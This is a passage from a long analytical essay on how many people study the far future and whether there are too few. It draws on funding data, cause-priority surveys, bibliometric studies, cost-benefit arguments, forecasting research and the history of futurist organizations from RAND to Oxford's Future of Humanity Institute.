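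Biosecurity received $2.6 million, and all other global catastrophic risks together received $161,000. So AI received 92% of the money for the three risk causes, compared with 43% in Todd's figures for 2019. The two figures cover different funders, and the fund may always have favored AI more than the movement did. The author's impression is that AI used to be the fund's largest cause without receiving most of its money, and that nuclear war, general resilience and other subjects once received a larger share. The post classifies organizations by their work over the last two years because many earlier recipients had recently switched to AI. Some of the rise in AI's share could therefore have happened even if the fund kept supporting the same organizations.

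The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that little was left for other views of the future. It lists $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and $15,950 for the Millennium Project, a futures research network. It lists much more, $750,000, for the forecasting site Metaculus. About $9.7 million of the total consisted of pledges to match other people's donations, so AI's share of the money that organizations actually receive could be somewhat different.

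Twelve evaluators estimated the marginal value of funding each application, so these grants reflect more than fashion. But most of the nine evaluators the fund names are known for their work on AI, and the group could choose only among the organizations that applied. The 86% reflects what one donor and a group of advisers thought was worth funding, not the share of people who work on AI.

### What people think and write about

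Hanson's complaint was mainly about attention, which is harder to measure than jobs or grants. Nobody seems to have surveyed the hundred thousand fans of AI risk about what they discuss in their spare time. The closest substitutes are surveys of effective altruists and counts of academic papers.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analyzed about 1,850 responses rating causes on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risk and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents rating each at or near the top of the scale. 35% called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health. Biosecurity came next, though only 15% called it a top priority.

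Only the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022. Nuclear security's rating has fallen since 2020. Ballan writes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for the research group Rethink Priorities, that nuclear security reached its lowest rating in 2024, but Pedersen and Moss mention record lows only for mental health and climate change.

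The same person can rate every cause a top priority, so the ratings don't measure shares. Respondents also answered a separate question about how the movement should divide its resources. On average, they gave 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), 37% to causes that help people in the near term, 24% to causes that help animals in the near term and 10% to everything else. These averages add up to 106%, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. Highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 39%, and less engaged respondents gave them 30%. Both figures are well below the 50% that the leaders gave to AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and broad long-term work in 2020, even though the leaders' split also had to cover general research and movement work.

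The causes people favor can differ a lot from the causes they work on. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, respondents most often chose global poverty as a top priority, followed by climate change and then AI. Yet among the most engaged respondents, three times as many worked on AI as on global poverty. This is probably partly because less engaged respondents, who often have jobs elsewhere, care more about poverty. The 2020 survey dropped the question about which cause people worked on, and there seems to be no comparable public breakdown of jobs for 2026. AI's ratings have risen since 2019, so its share of jobs probably has too, but the ratings aren't enough to tell by how much.

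Academic papers include work from outside effective altruism. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly work, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". In July 2024 there were 3,437. To find out what these documents were about, the researchers used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents cited it, because citing a famous book is weak evidence of a paper's subject.

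A computer program then grouped similar documents into clusters. The researchers read titles and abstracts to name the clusters and threw out the irrelevant ones, such as papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the network, and the researchers looked through those by hand.

They ended up with 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four of the clusters are about particular dangers or technologies:

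- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- pandemics
- emerging biotechnologies

The other six clusters cover the foundations of the field, governance, transhumanism, risk management, reasoning about risk, and resilience and food security. AI had the most papers, with climate change a close second. The preprint of *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* estimates that around a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, and that nearly all the other clusters discuss it at least in part. The field produces about 150 documents a year, so a quarter is fewer than 40.

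This share is far smaller than AI's share of the people or the grants. One reason is that the search misses much of the technical work on AI safety, which researchers often publish on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum instead of in journals. It also misses papers that never use either phrase, including one by Jehn himself on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war.

The most surprising gap is nuclear war, which has no cluster of its own. Scholars studied it for decades before anyone wrote about "existential risk", and they have kept their own vocabulary and literature. Other institutions have very different priorities. When Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations digital library for existential dangers, 69% of the mentions they found were about nuclear war.

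The estimate that AI accounts for a quarter of the papers could be too high or too low, depending on which missing literature one adds. Suppose the field publishes 150 papers a year and 38 of them are about AI. Adding 100 papers by nuclear specialists would lower AI's share to 15%, while adding 100 technical papers on AI safety would raise it to 55%.

Paper counts have two other weaknesses. They count prolific authors many times, and in the food security cluster a small group writes most of the papers. They can also shift quickly as researchers' attention changes. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same, probably because researchers had turned to COVID-19.

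Jehn and colleagues complain about AI's dominance more mildly than Hanson does. They would like more research on other dangers, especially nuclear war and ecosystem collapse, but they don't ask for less on AI. Their view carries some weight because they work in the field. They also have an interest in the matter, since several of them work on the subjects they consider neglected.

### The missing futurists

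These shares usually leave out professional futurists, who are hard to include because much of their writing can't easily be sorted by cause. In *A movement matured*, Daye (2023) examined which works tended to be cited together in 500 futures studies publications from the previous ten years. The cited works fell into four clusters, which covered the political and intellectual program of futures studies, its theory of knowledge, its methods, and scenarios as its main technique. None of these is a cause like AI risk or biosecurity.

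Futurists may still study AI or nuclear war even if neither appears in Daye's clusters, because the method finds works that authors cite in common. A paper on the future of farming and another on the future of policing may share no sources except a handbook on writing scenarios. The clusters would then include the handbook but not farming or policing.

A better count would sort the articles themselves by subject. The Millennium Project's *Exploring the research dynamics of futures studies* (2023) reports that Simone Di Zio and three colleagues analyzed about thirty years of work in six leading futures journals using topic modeling, which finds groups of words that often occur together. Someone could go through the same articles and record whether each deals with AI risk, another cause or only method.

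The best clue so far comes from Jehn and colleagues, who looked at where researchers publish work on catastrophic risk. *Futures* was one of the most common journals, but it was prominent only in the cluster on the field's foundations. Papers in the AI cluster were more likely to appear in *AI & Society*. This suggests that AI risk researchers and futurists mostly publish in different places, though it is weak evidence of how often futurists write about AI for one another.

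Including the futurists could greatly change AI's share. Todd's three risk causes had 765 people in 2019, 56% of them working on AI. Adding the roughly 500 members of the Association of Professional Futurists would lower AI's share to 34% if none of them worked on AI, or to 44% if a quarter did.

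## Judging whether there are too few

The most common argument that too few people think seriously about the far future compares the number of academic papers on human extinction with the number on subjects that seem trivial. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) charts how many papers the database Scopus listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate (a chemical compound) and human extinction. There were about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, found it striking that such an important subject got so little attention.

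The numbers depend heavily on the search term. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and reported the results in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They found 100 papers on human extinction and 2,103 on dung beetles, but also 7,166 on genocide. In JSTOR, which mostly covers the humanities and social sciences, they got 66,809 results for human extinction, more than for genocide. That figure is implausibly high as a count of works about human extinction, and the search probably picked up texts that merely contain both words.

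Bostrom conceded in a note that much academic work bears on individual existential risks, and that only work on existential risk or human extinction as such is rare. The chart would include a philosopher's papers about extinction but not the papers of a virologist who studies smallpox, even though the virologist may do more to prevent extinction.

Even a perfect count wouldn't prove a shortage, because a shortage depends on what the next paper would add. If the first fifty papers on human extinction contained everything useful on the subject, the fifty-first would be worthless. A subject's importance doesn't show that more work would help, either. The death of the sun will matter more than potato blight, but one more biologist can help with the blight and not with the sun. A small count is still some evidence of a shortage, though weak, because easy and valuable work is more likely to remain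 undone when few people have tried it.

More papers would not necessarily fix the problem either. Bostrom worried that new money would go mostly to minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, while the largest risks remained neglected.

### Why nobody pays for enough of it

Economists have a reason to expect a shortage even without counting papers. A public good is something people can use without paying for it or leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for one gets only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom applies this reasoning to safety from extinction. It also applies to knowledge about the far future, since anyone can use a published method for, say, growing food under a darkened sky.

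Suppose a study costs $1 million and is worth one cent to each of the world's 8 billion people. Its total value is $80 million, but no individual would pay more than a cent for it. The United States, with 330 million people, would get $3.3 million of the benefit and should be willing to pay for the whole study itself. A country of 5 million people would get $50,000 and would do better to wait for someone else to pay.

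The problem is worse when the benefits also go to people who haven't been born yet. If the study also helps ten future people for every person alive today, even a world government that cared only about its living citizens would count just one eleventh of the benefit. Bostrom points out that future people would gladly pay us to protect their existence, but they have no way to do so.

This is a good reason to expect too little work on the far future, but it doesn't show how large the shortage is. The same argument applies to number theory and medieval history, yet taxpayers and universities support thousands of people in those fields. Philanthropists fund some work on the far future, and some people do it for free because they enjoy it. However, governments are probably worse at correcting this shortage than most others, because people who will be alive in 2300 can't vote now, whereas voters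 who pay for cancer research may benefit from it themselves.

The argument also assumes that the knowledge is beneficial. Anyone can use an article that explains how to make a pandemic worse, too, and the harm falls on people other than its author. Bostrom himself warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies. So the incentives that produce too little useful thinking about the future can also produce too much harmful thinking.

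### Spending that pays off for people alive today

Many people don't think we owe much to people who may never exist. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

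They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in the next decade in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

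Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
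3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the cost. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic.

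Most of the steps are deliberately cautious, but the assumed reduction in risk is a judgement. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. That is plausible, because it means the measures would remove about a twentieth of the starting risk. They would break even if they removed about a thirtieth. But Shulman and Thornley have no data on how much risk the measures would remove, and the starting risk is an estimate by someone who studies the far future.

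If they are right, governments spend too little on safety, but that doesn't show that too few people think about the far future. About $300 billion of the itemized costs is for biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Governments could buy much of this without hiring anyone to study the far future. A stronger argument for having more of these people is that somebody has to work out what to buy. If better research made $400 billion of spending 1% more effective, the improvement would be worth $4 billion, enough to pay 20,000 people $200,000 each for a year.

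### One part in 40 billion

A similar calculation can be done for a single future thinker. Suppose that employing one costs $200,000 a year, and that each of the 8 billion people alive is worth $1 million, far less than American agencies assume. Preventing certain extinction would then be worth $8 quadrillion. The thinker pays for themselves by lowering the chance of extinction by

$200,000 / $8,000,000,000,000,000 = 1/40,000,000,000,

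or one part in 40 billion for each year of work.

That target seems very easy because it compares funding the thinker with spending nothing. Too few people study the far future only if one more would do more good there than elsewhere, so a fairer comparison is with the best alternative. GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria, so $200,000 could save 40. To match that, the thinker would have to lower the chance of extinction by 40 in 8 billion, or one part in 200 million, which is 200 times harder.

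| What the thinker has to match | Required cut in extinction risk per year of work |
| --- | --- |
| The $200,000 cost, counting 8 billion people | 1 in 40 billion |
| The $200,000 cost, counting only Americans at $11.8 million each | 1 in 19 billion |
| 40 lives saved with bed nets | 1 in 200 million |

Nobody knows which of these targets a typical thinker meets. Suppose there are 2,000 future thinkers and together they lower this year's chance of extinction by one in a million. The average thinker then lowers it by one in 2 billion, which is 20 times the reduction needed to cover the cost but a tenth of the reduction needed to match the bed nets. If together they lower the chance by one in 10,000 instead, the average thinker does ten times as much good as the bed nets. No experiment could distinguish these two cases. The next person to join would also probably add less than the average.

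There is some reason to doubt the higher figure. One in 10,000 a year is the minimum reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from measures costing up to $40 billion a year, while 2,000 thinkers would cost $400 million. Thinkers could be a hundred times more cost-effective than vaccines and wastewater monitoring if their work leads governments to pay for such measures, but not if governments ignore it. Thinkers could also do harm, for instance by giving someone a dangerous idea.

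Counting future people may not solve this problem, even though it makes the stakes so large that almost any effect is enough. Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support 10 million billion future lives. On that basis, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people. But Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such calculations leave out things that greatly reduce the result.

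To reach the far future, humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years in Bostrom's example would require the risk of extinction to fall to about two in a million per century and stay there. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People alive today can probably lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less influence over the risk a million years from now.

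Another is background risk. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if something else is likely to end civilization soon afterwards. Thorstad reworked an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. If *b* is that risk per century, *r* is the risk per century from all causes, and 10 billion people are alive at any time, then cutting *b* by 1% in this century alone gains

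10¹² × 0.01*b* / *r* life-years.

With *b* at 0.00005 and *r* at 0.2, this is 2.5 million life-years, at $100,000 each. The original estimate for the same *b* was $50. Good global health charities gain a life-year for about $100, so this correction changes which cause looks better. It also oddly implies that people who think humanity is in great danger should value preventing any one danger less, unless they expect the overall risk to fall sharply and stay low.

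Thorstad also thinks the assumed populations are far too large. If birth rates settle below the level needed to replace each generation, as many demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born. Preventing extinction would be about four times as valuable if we counted 25 billion of them than if we counted only people alive today. With Bostrom's figure, it would be over a million times as valuable.

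These objections mostly don't apply to the sum for a single thinker, because it counts only people who already exist. Background risk makes a small difference, since at 20% per century, someone with 40 years left to live has a 91% chance of avoiding any other catastrophe in that time. A more general objection does apply. Thorstad notes that if people overlooked three important factors in these models, they have probably overlooked others. So the sum shows that a very small effect would justify one more thinker, but we still need some evidence that thinkers have an effect.

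### What long-range forecasts have achieved

Someone who thinks about the future may have no effect because they learn nothing true about it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which relies on such forecasts when it makes grants. He mainly found that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

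Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what would count as reliable. Others are precise. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only a few percent too high. But forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with, which makes it hard to know whether a correct forecast took any skill. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

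He concluded that we don't know how well long-range forecasting works, not that it fails. A good experiment would take at least ten years to produce results, and few people had started one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that various countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also gave the probability that various borders would change. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly. Over 25 years, the predicted change happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

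The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, who were also well educated.

| | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Specialists' false alarms | Others' false alarms |
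| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

The false alarm rate here is the share of forecasts above 50% that were for something that didn't happen. The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the others, and also beat the simple strategy of always predicting the average rate of change. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

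So knowledge of a subject can sometimes improve forecasts 25 years ahead. The study was small, with only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions and that the period turned out to be calm.

Their results on nuclear war show how little such a record may reveal about catastrophes. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better only because nobody did. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%.

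AI forecasts can be checked sooner, and the recent results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

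Forecasters predicted AI progress over a single year fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group underestimated AI's score by 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

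The results on nuclear weapons suggest that specialists can know things about the future that clever generalists don't, although specialists had no overall advantage in the border forecasts or the 2022 tournament. This gives some support to adding people who study a subject in depth. The case for adding large numbers of forecasters is weaker, because each additional forecast improves the average by less. Tetlock and colleagues found this pattern, although averaging helped most with the 25-year forecasts.

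Forecasting is also only part of the work. Someone can find a way to feed people after a nuclear war without knowing when, or even whether, the war will happen. Hanson's scenarios are similarly useful if they show people what to prepare for. This kind of work is even harder to score than forecasts, so our best evidence is about forecasting, which may be the least important part of the job.

### Too few people, or too few kinds of people

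In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, welcome the growth of research on human extinction but argue that it depends too much on one set of beliefs, which they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines longtermism with the hope that technology will take humanity beyond its biological limits, and with the moral view that the best future is the one with the most total well-being. Few people hold all of these beliefs. If Cremer and Kemp are right, hiring another thousand people who do would do little to improve the field's judgment.

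Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs affect the research itself, starting with its definitions. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest technological power it could achieve. Someone content with a peaceful, low-tech future wouldn't call that a catastrophe. The beliefs can also affect the remedies. Bostrom suggests that some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual, which may seem reasonable if the alternative is losing an astronomically large future. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity could die out separately from what an ideal future would be. They also want a more diverse field and more democratic control over its recommendations.

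Schuster and Woods similarly argue that scholars of existential risk ignore both a huge body of work on genocide and what Indigenous peoples have learned from surviving the destruction of their societies. This is a fair criticism, since people who study how humanity might recover from a collapse could learn a lot from communities that have recovered from one. But when Schuster and Woods searched for papers, they found about 70 times as many on genocide as on human extinction, which supports Bostrom's claim that extinction itself gets little attention.

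Defenders of the field can reply that its main conclusion doesn't depend on the techno-utopian approach. Bostrom lists several other reasons to prevent extinction, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and that most people would probably support it after careful discussion. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from the interests of living Americans. They even agree with part of the criticism, since they think a democratic government shouldn't base its policy on the enormous value of future generations when most of its citizens don't share that view. This reply works well for the claim that extinction would be terrible, but less well for choices about which dangers to study first or how much freedom to give up for safety, because those depend more on people's values.

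The field also isn't as uniform as the criticism suggests. Thorstad published his critique of the mathematics of existential risk as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford group closely associated with longtermism. Jehn, Kemp and their colleagues found a cluster of research on climate change almost as large as the one on AI. But most of effective altruism's money in 2019 came from a single funder, and researchers who depend on one funder have a reason not to disagree with it too openly.

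A third reply is that wider participation could make the field's predictions worse, since non-specialists did worse than specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. However, Cremer and Kemp are largely concerned with whose values should guide decisions that affect everyone, and being good at prediction doesn't give anyone better values.

There is also a statistical reason to care about variety. Suppose *n* people estimate the same risk, their errors have the same typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. The typical error of their average is then

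*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, ten people have a typical error of 0.74*s*. Adding 990 more who think the same way would lower it only to 0.71*s*. Instead replacing some of the ten to make the group's assumptions more varied, so that *ρ* falls to 0.2, would lower it to 0.53*s*.

This criticism applies only when everyone is answering the same question. A thousand biologists with identical opinions can still run a thousand different experiments, so large numbers of people are more useful for developing vaccines than for judging how likely a pandemic is. Much of the work on the far future is closer to judging than to experimenting, so the criticism is more serious there.

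Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors correlate among people who study the far future. The 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would allow a first attempt, because the organizers have individual forecasts from both experts and generalists.

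## Adding new people: what past attempts achieved

If too few people study the far future, someone has to find more and usually pay them. People have tried to do this since at least the 1930s, with mixed results.

The novelist H. G. Wells made an early appeal for whole faculties of professors of foresight in *Wanted*, a talk the BBC broadcast in November 1932. He complained that the world had thousands of professors of history and hundreds of thousands of students, but nobody working full time on what new inventions would lead to. "There isn't a single Professor of Foresight in the world," he said. A New Zealand newspaper reported the talk at length in January 1933 under the headline *Is It War?*.

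His main example was the motor car. He argued that by 1900 anyone could have seen that cars would become cheap. They would therefore fill the roads, take traffic from the railways, change where people lived, and let a man commit a murder in Devonshire overnight and have breakfast in London. Yet nobody improved the roads until they were congested, or adjusted the railways until they were bankrupt.

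Wells's argument relies heavily on hindsight. In 1932 he could list the consequences that had happened, while a professor in 1900 would have had to pick them out from many possible ones that never did. But some of the consequences were foreseeable. Rejeski and Olson point out in *Has Futurism Failed?* that Wells himself had anticipated the problems of urban sprawl in a book from the start of the century. That weakens his case in another way, because the roads filled up even though a famous writer had foreseen the problem, and a Professor of Foresight might have been ignored too.

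Wells also warned in the talk that people would soon be able to send explosives through the air to any chosen spot. Less than twelve years later, German flying bombs were hitting London. No university seems to have acted on his proposal, and substantial funding for studying the future came only after the war, from the military.

### The Air Force, the Ford Foundation and 30,000 subscribers

The US Air Force created RAND, a think tank, partly because new weapons took so long to develop that planners had to guess what their enemies could do decades later. One of its researchers, Herman Kahn, wrote scenarios that showed military planners where their decisions might lead. In 1964, two others, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, published a forecast based on the Delphi method, which works roughly like this:

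1. Researchers ask a group of experts how likely various developments are and when they might happen.
2. They tell the experts what the majority thinks and invite them to revise their answers.
3. They repeat this until the answers converge.

Helmer said the new approach would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as problems in physics. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, notes that the method treated agreement as accuracy. This is a serious flaw, because experts can move closer to agreement without learning anything about the event they are predicting. If their dates for an event are spread over 30 years, and everyone moves halfway toward the middle in each round, the spread falls to seven and a half years after two rounds.

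Several RAND researchers thought their methods could help society as a whole and left to set up their own organizations. One of these, the Institute for the Future, opened in 1968. Andersson describes it as a "civilian RAND". It began with public-spirited projects, such as a report modeled on the president's State of the Union address. By the late 1970s its main product was a ten-year forecast for paying clients, possibly because public money had become scarce. The institute still exists, so the change may have saved it. But a ten-year forecast doesn't reach the far future, and most of the people doing this work wouldn't count as future thinkers under even the middling definition.

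In France, the political scientist Bertrand de Jouvenel had a single large funder, the Ford Foundation. In 1962 he asked it to pay for essays by prominent thinkers on the future of democratic institutions. He called the project Futuribles, a contraction of the French for "possible futures". The foundation wanted a liberal alternative to the Marxist planning that was spreading in poorer countries, and it sent de Jouvenel to Poona in India to open a second office. But he became much more interested in the philosophical question of how anyone can know anything about the future. People at the foundation complained that he had strayed from its goal, and it didn't renew the grant when it ran out in 1967.

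Andersson also mentions another historian's suggestion that American interest in France declined after President de Gaulle pulled the country out of NATO's military command in 1966. Either way, Futuribles depended on a funder whose main concern was the Cold War. It survived the loss of the grant, and *The past and current state of futurist associations around the world*, an article on the consultant Ross Dawson's website, lists it among the active associations.

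Government posts did not last either. By 1975 the research service of the US Congress had a Futures Research Group with five analysts. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the effects of new technologies much as Wells had wanted. The research group disappeared in the early 1980s, and Congress closed the office in 1995, suspecting it of a liberal bias. Rejeski and Olson connect these closures with Ronald Reagan's election, since people who want government to do less see less need for it to plan ahead.

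The World Future Society gathered far more people than any of these. Edward Cornish, a journalist, started it in his kitchen in 1966. Its members paid for it, so it didn't need money from a foundation or an air force, and in return they got a glossy magazine, *The Futurist*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Futurists take a sober look forward and a critical look back* (1984) reported that the society had 30,000 members and that some 3,000 people had come to its assembly in Washington that June. Hines (2016), in *Can I get a job as a Futurist?*, puts its peak membership at just over 30,000, in the 1980s.

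The later figures come from Hines, from a critical essay by the futurist Richard Slaughter (2008) in *Asleep at the wheel*, and from a conference report by the consultancy AAI Foresight (2016).

| Date | Members | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 30,000 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| About 2006 | 25,000 claimed, probably 17,500 at most | Slaughter |
| Early 2016 | 5,800 | Hines |
| July 2016 | almost 3,000 | AAI Foresight |

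The society wouldn't give Slaughter a current membership figure, so he looked up the magazine's circulation, which was 17,500 in 2006. Every member received the magazine, so membership was probably no higher. The drop from 5,800 to under 3,000 in a few months looks too sudden to be real, and the two figures may count different things. But the society had also just stopped printing the magazine to save money, and members at the 2016 conference complained that they no longer had anything to show people who might join.

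Slaughter blames the decline on the society itself. He describes it as an aging, inward-looking family business that called itself a world organization but did almost nothing outside North America, and he considers its magazine too shallow for serious thought. He isn't neutral, because the society had refused to promote a collection of futures writing that he edited. But others also noticed the members' age, and the society's refusal to give out basic figures is also a bad sign. The internet probably hurt the society too, since it gave people free reading about new technology.

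It is hard to say how many future thinkers the society added. Hines calls most early futurists hobbyists, and reading a magazine every other month doesn't amount to two hours a week, so many of the 30,000 wouldn't have met even the loose definition. The society seems to have been more useful for bringing people into the field. Slaughter was writing a thesis on futures in education, a subject unheard of in Britain, when he went to the society's 1980 conference in Toronto and met people who were already teaching it in schools. He went home much more confident in the subject and stayed in it for decades. The Association of Professional Futurists split off from the society in 2002.

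The whole field shrank along with it. Rejeski and Olson think American futurism peaked around 1980. After that, critics could point to failed predictions, such as that automation would create a society of leisure, and many leading figures died without successors of the same standing. In the 2000s Michael Marien, who edited a review of the field's literature, estimated that people were publishing about half as much on the future as in the mid-1970s. So the number of people thinking about the future can fall even while the population and the universities are growing.

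### Few professors, many consultants

Hines estimates that there are one to two dozen graduate programs in foresight worldwide. In the United States, only the programs at Houston and Hawaii have lasted, and Hines later called the state of the subject in the country "precarious". Even Houston's program nearly closed in the mid-2000s. Other universities have offered single courses, usually because one interested professor found room for them.

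Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at Hawaii, thinks the subject doesn't fit into a university. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge* (1996), he sorts academic subjects into natural sciences, humanities, performing arts, social sciences and applied professions. Futures studies has something in common with several of these but belongs to none, so academics judge it by the wrong standards. Scientists, for instance, expect it to make predictions, but Dator insists that the future can't be predicted. He also found a nineteen-page index of American graduate programs that didn't mention futures studies, though a few universities taught it.

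This can't be the whole explanation. Dator says that environmental studies, women's studies and peace studies were all growing, and they don't fit his five groups very well either. Many students wanted to take those subjects, which was mostly not true of futures studies. Those fields also had existing evidence to study, such as polluted rivers or the records of past wars. Dator's own list of what a good futurist needs must have made hiring harder, because a committee can't easily use it to compare two candidates. It includes the widest possible knowledge of the social sciences, new developments in the natural sciences, law, philosophy and as many civilizations as possible, along with "incurable optimism".

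The shortage also perpetuates itself, because universities mostly hire people with doctorates and very few offer one in foresight. Houston's master's program has around 30 students in a typical semester, but only about six graduate each year because many don't finish. In a survey of 46 of its alumni, 32% said they had found work because of the degree. At that rate, about two graduates a year would find work because of it.

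Companies were more willing to pay than universities were. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up Kahn's scenarios in the late 1960s, considered what would happen if Middle Eastern oil supplies were disrupted, and diversified its sources before the embargo of 1973–74. Rejeski and Olson call this a success, and it probably was, though nobody knows how many other companies wrote scenarios that didn't help. Stories like this helped consultants sell their services, but their clients mostly cared about the near future.

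Consulting didn't provide many steady jobs either. Social Technologies, a firm that regularly hired Houston graduates, had 40 employees at its peak but suffered badly in the 2008 recession and eventually disappeared. When Hines searched a large American job site in November 2015, he found one advertisement for a futurist, and was surprised to find any. Much of the work went to well-known personalities who brought in partners for individual projects, so beginners found it very hard to get started. Some futurists also looked down on colleagues who worked for profit. Hines thinks the field's reluctance to talk about jobs has harmed it, and he is probably right, since his prospective students most often asked whether they could find one.

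### Nineteen years at Oxford

The existential risk institutes avoided some of these problems by not trying to found a new discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute hired philosophers, mathematicians and others who already had ordinary academic qualifications, and gave them time to work on very large questions. Nick Bostrom started it at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computer consultant who had become a major donor to the university. It grew from a handful of researchers to several dozen. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed up to about £13 million to it, depending partly on how many people it hired.

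The institute closed on April 16, 2024, for reasons other than a lack of money. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In the institute's final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg blamed slow university bureaucracy. One administrator had counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

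This is only one side's account, and Oxford hasn't explained its reasons in detail. Some outsiders linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and apologized for in January 2023. The email may have influenced the final decision, but the hiring freeze began more than two years before the apology.

The institute probably added more future thinkers than it employed. It ran a program that paid people early in their careers for two years while they worked out what to study. Its AI policy researchers left in 2021 to form the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was independent, so it was unaffected when Oxford closed the institute. Many researchers who never worked at the institute use ideas it developed, including Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

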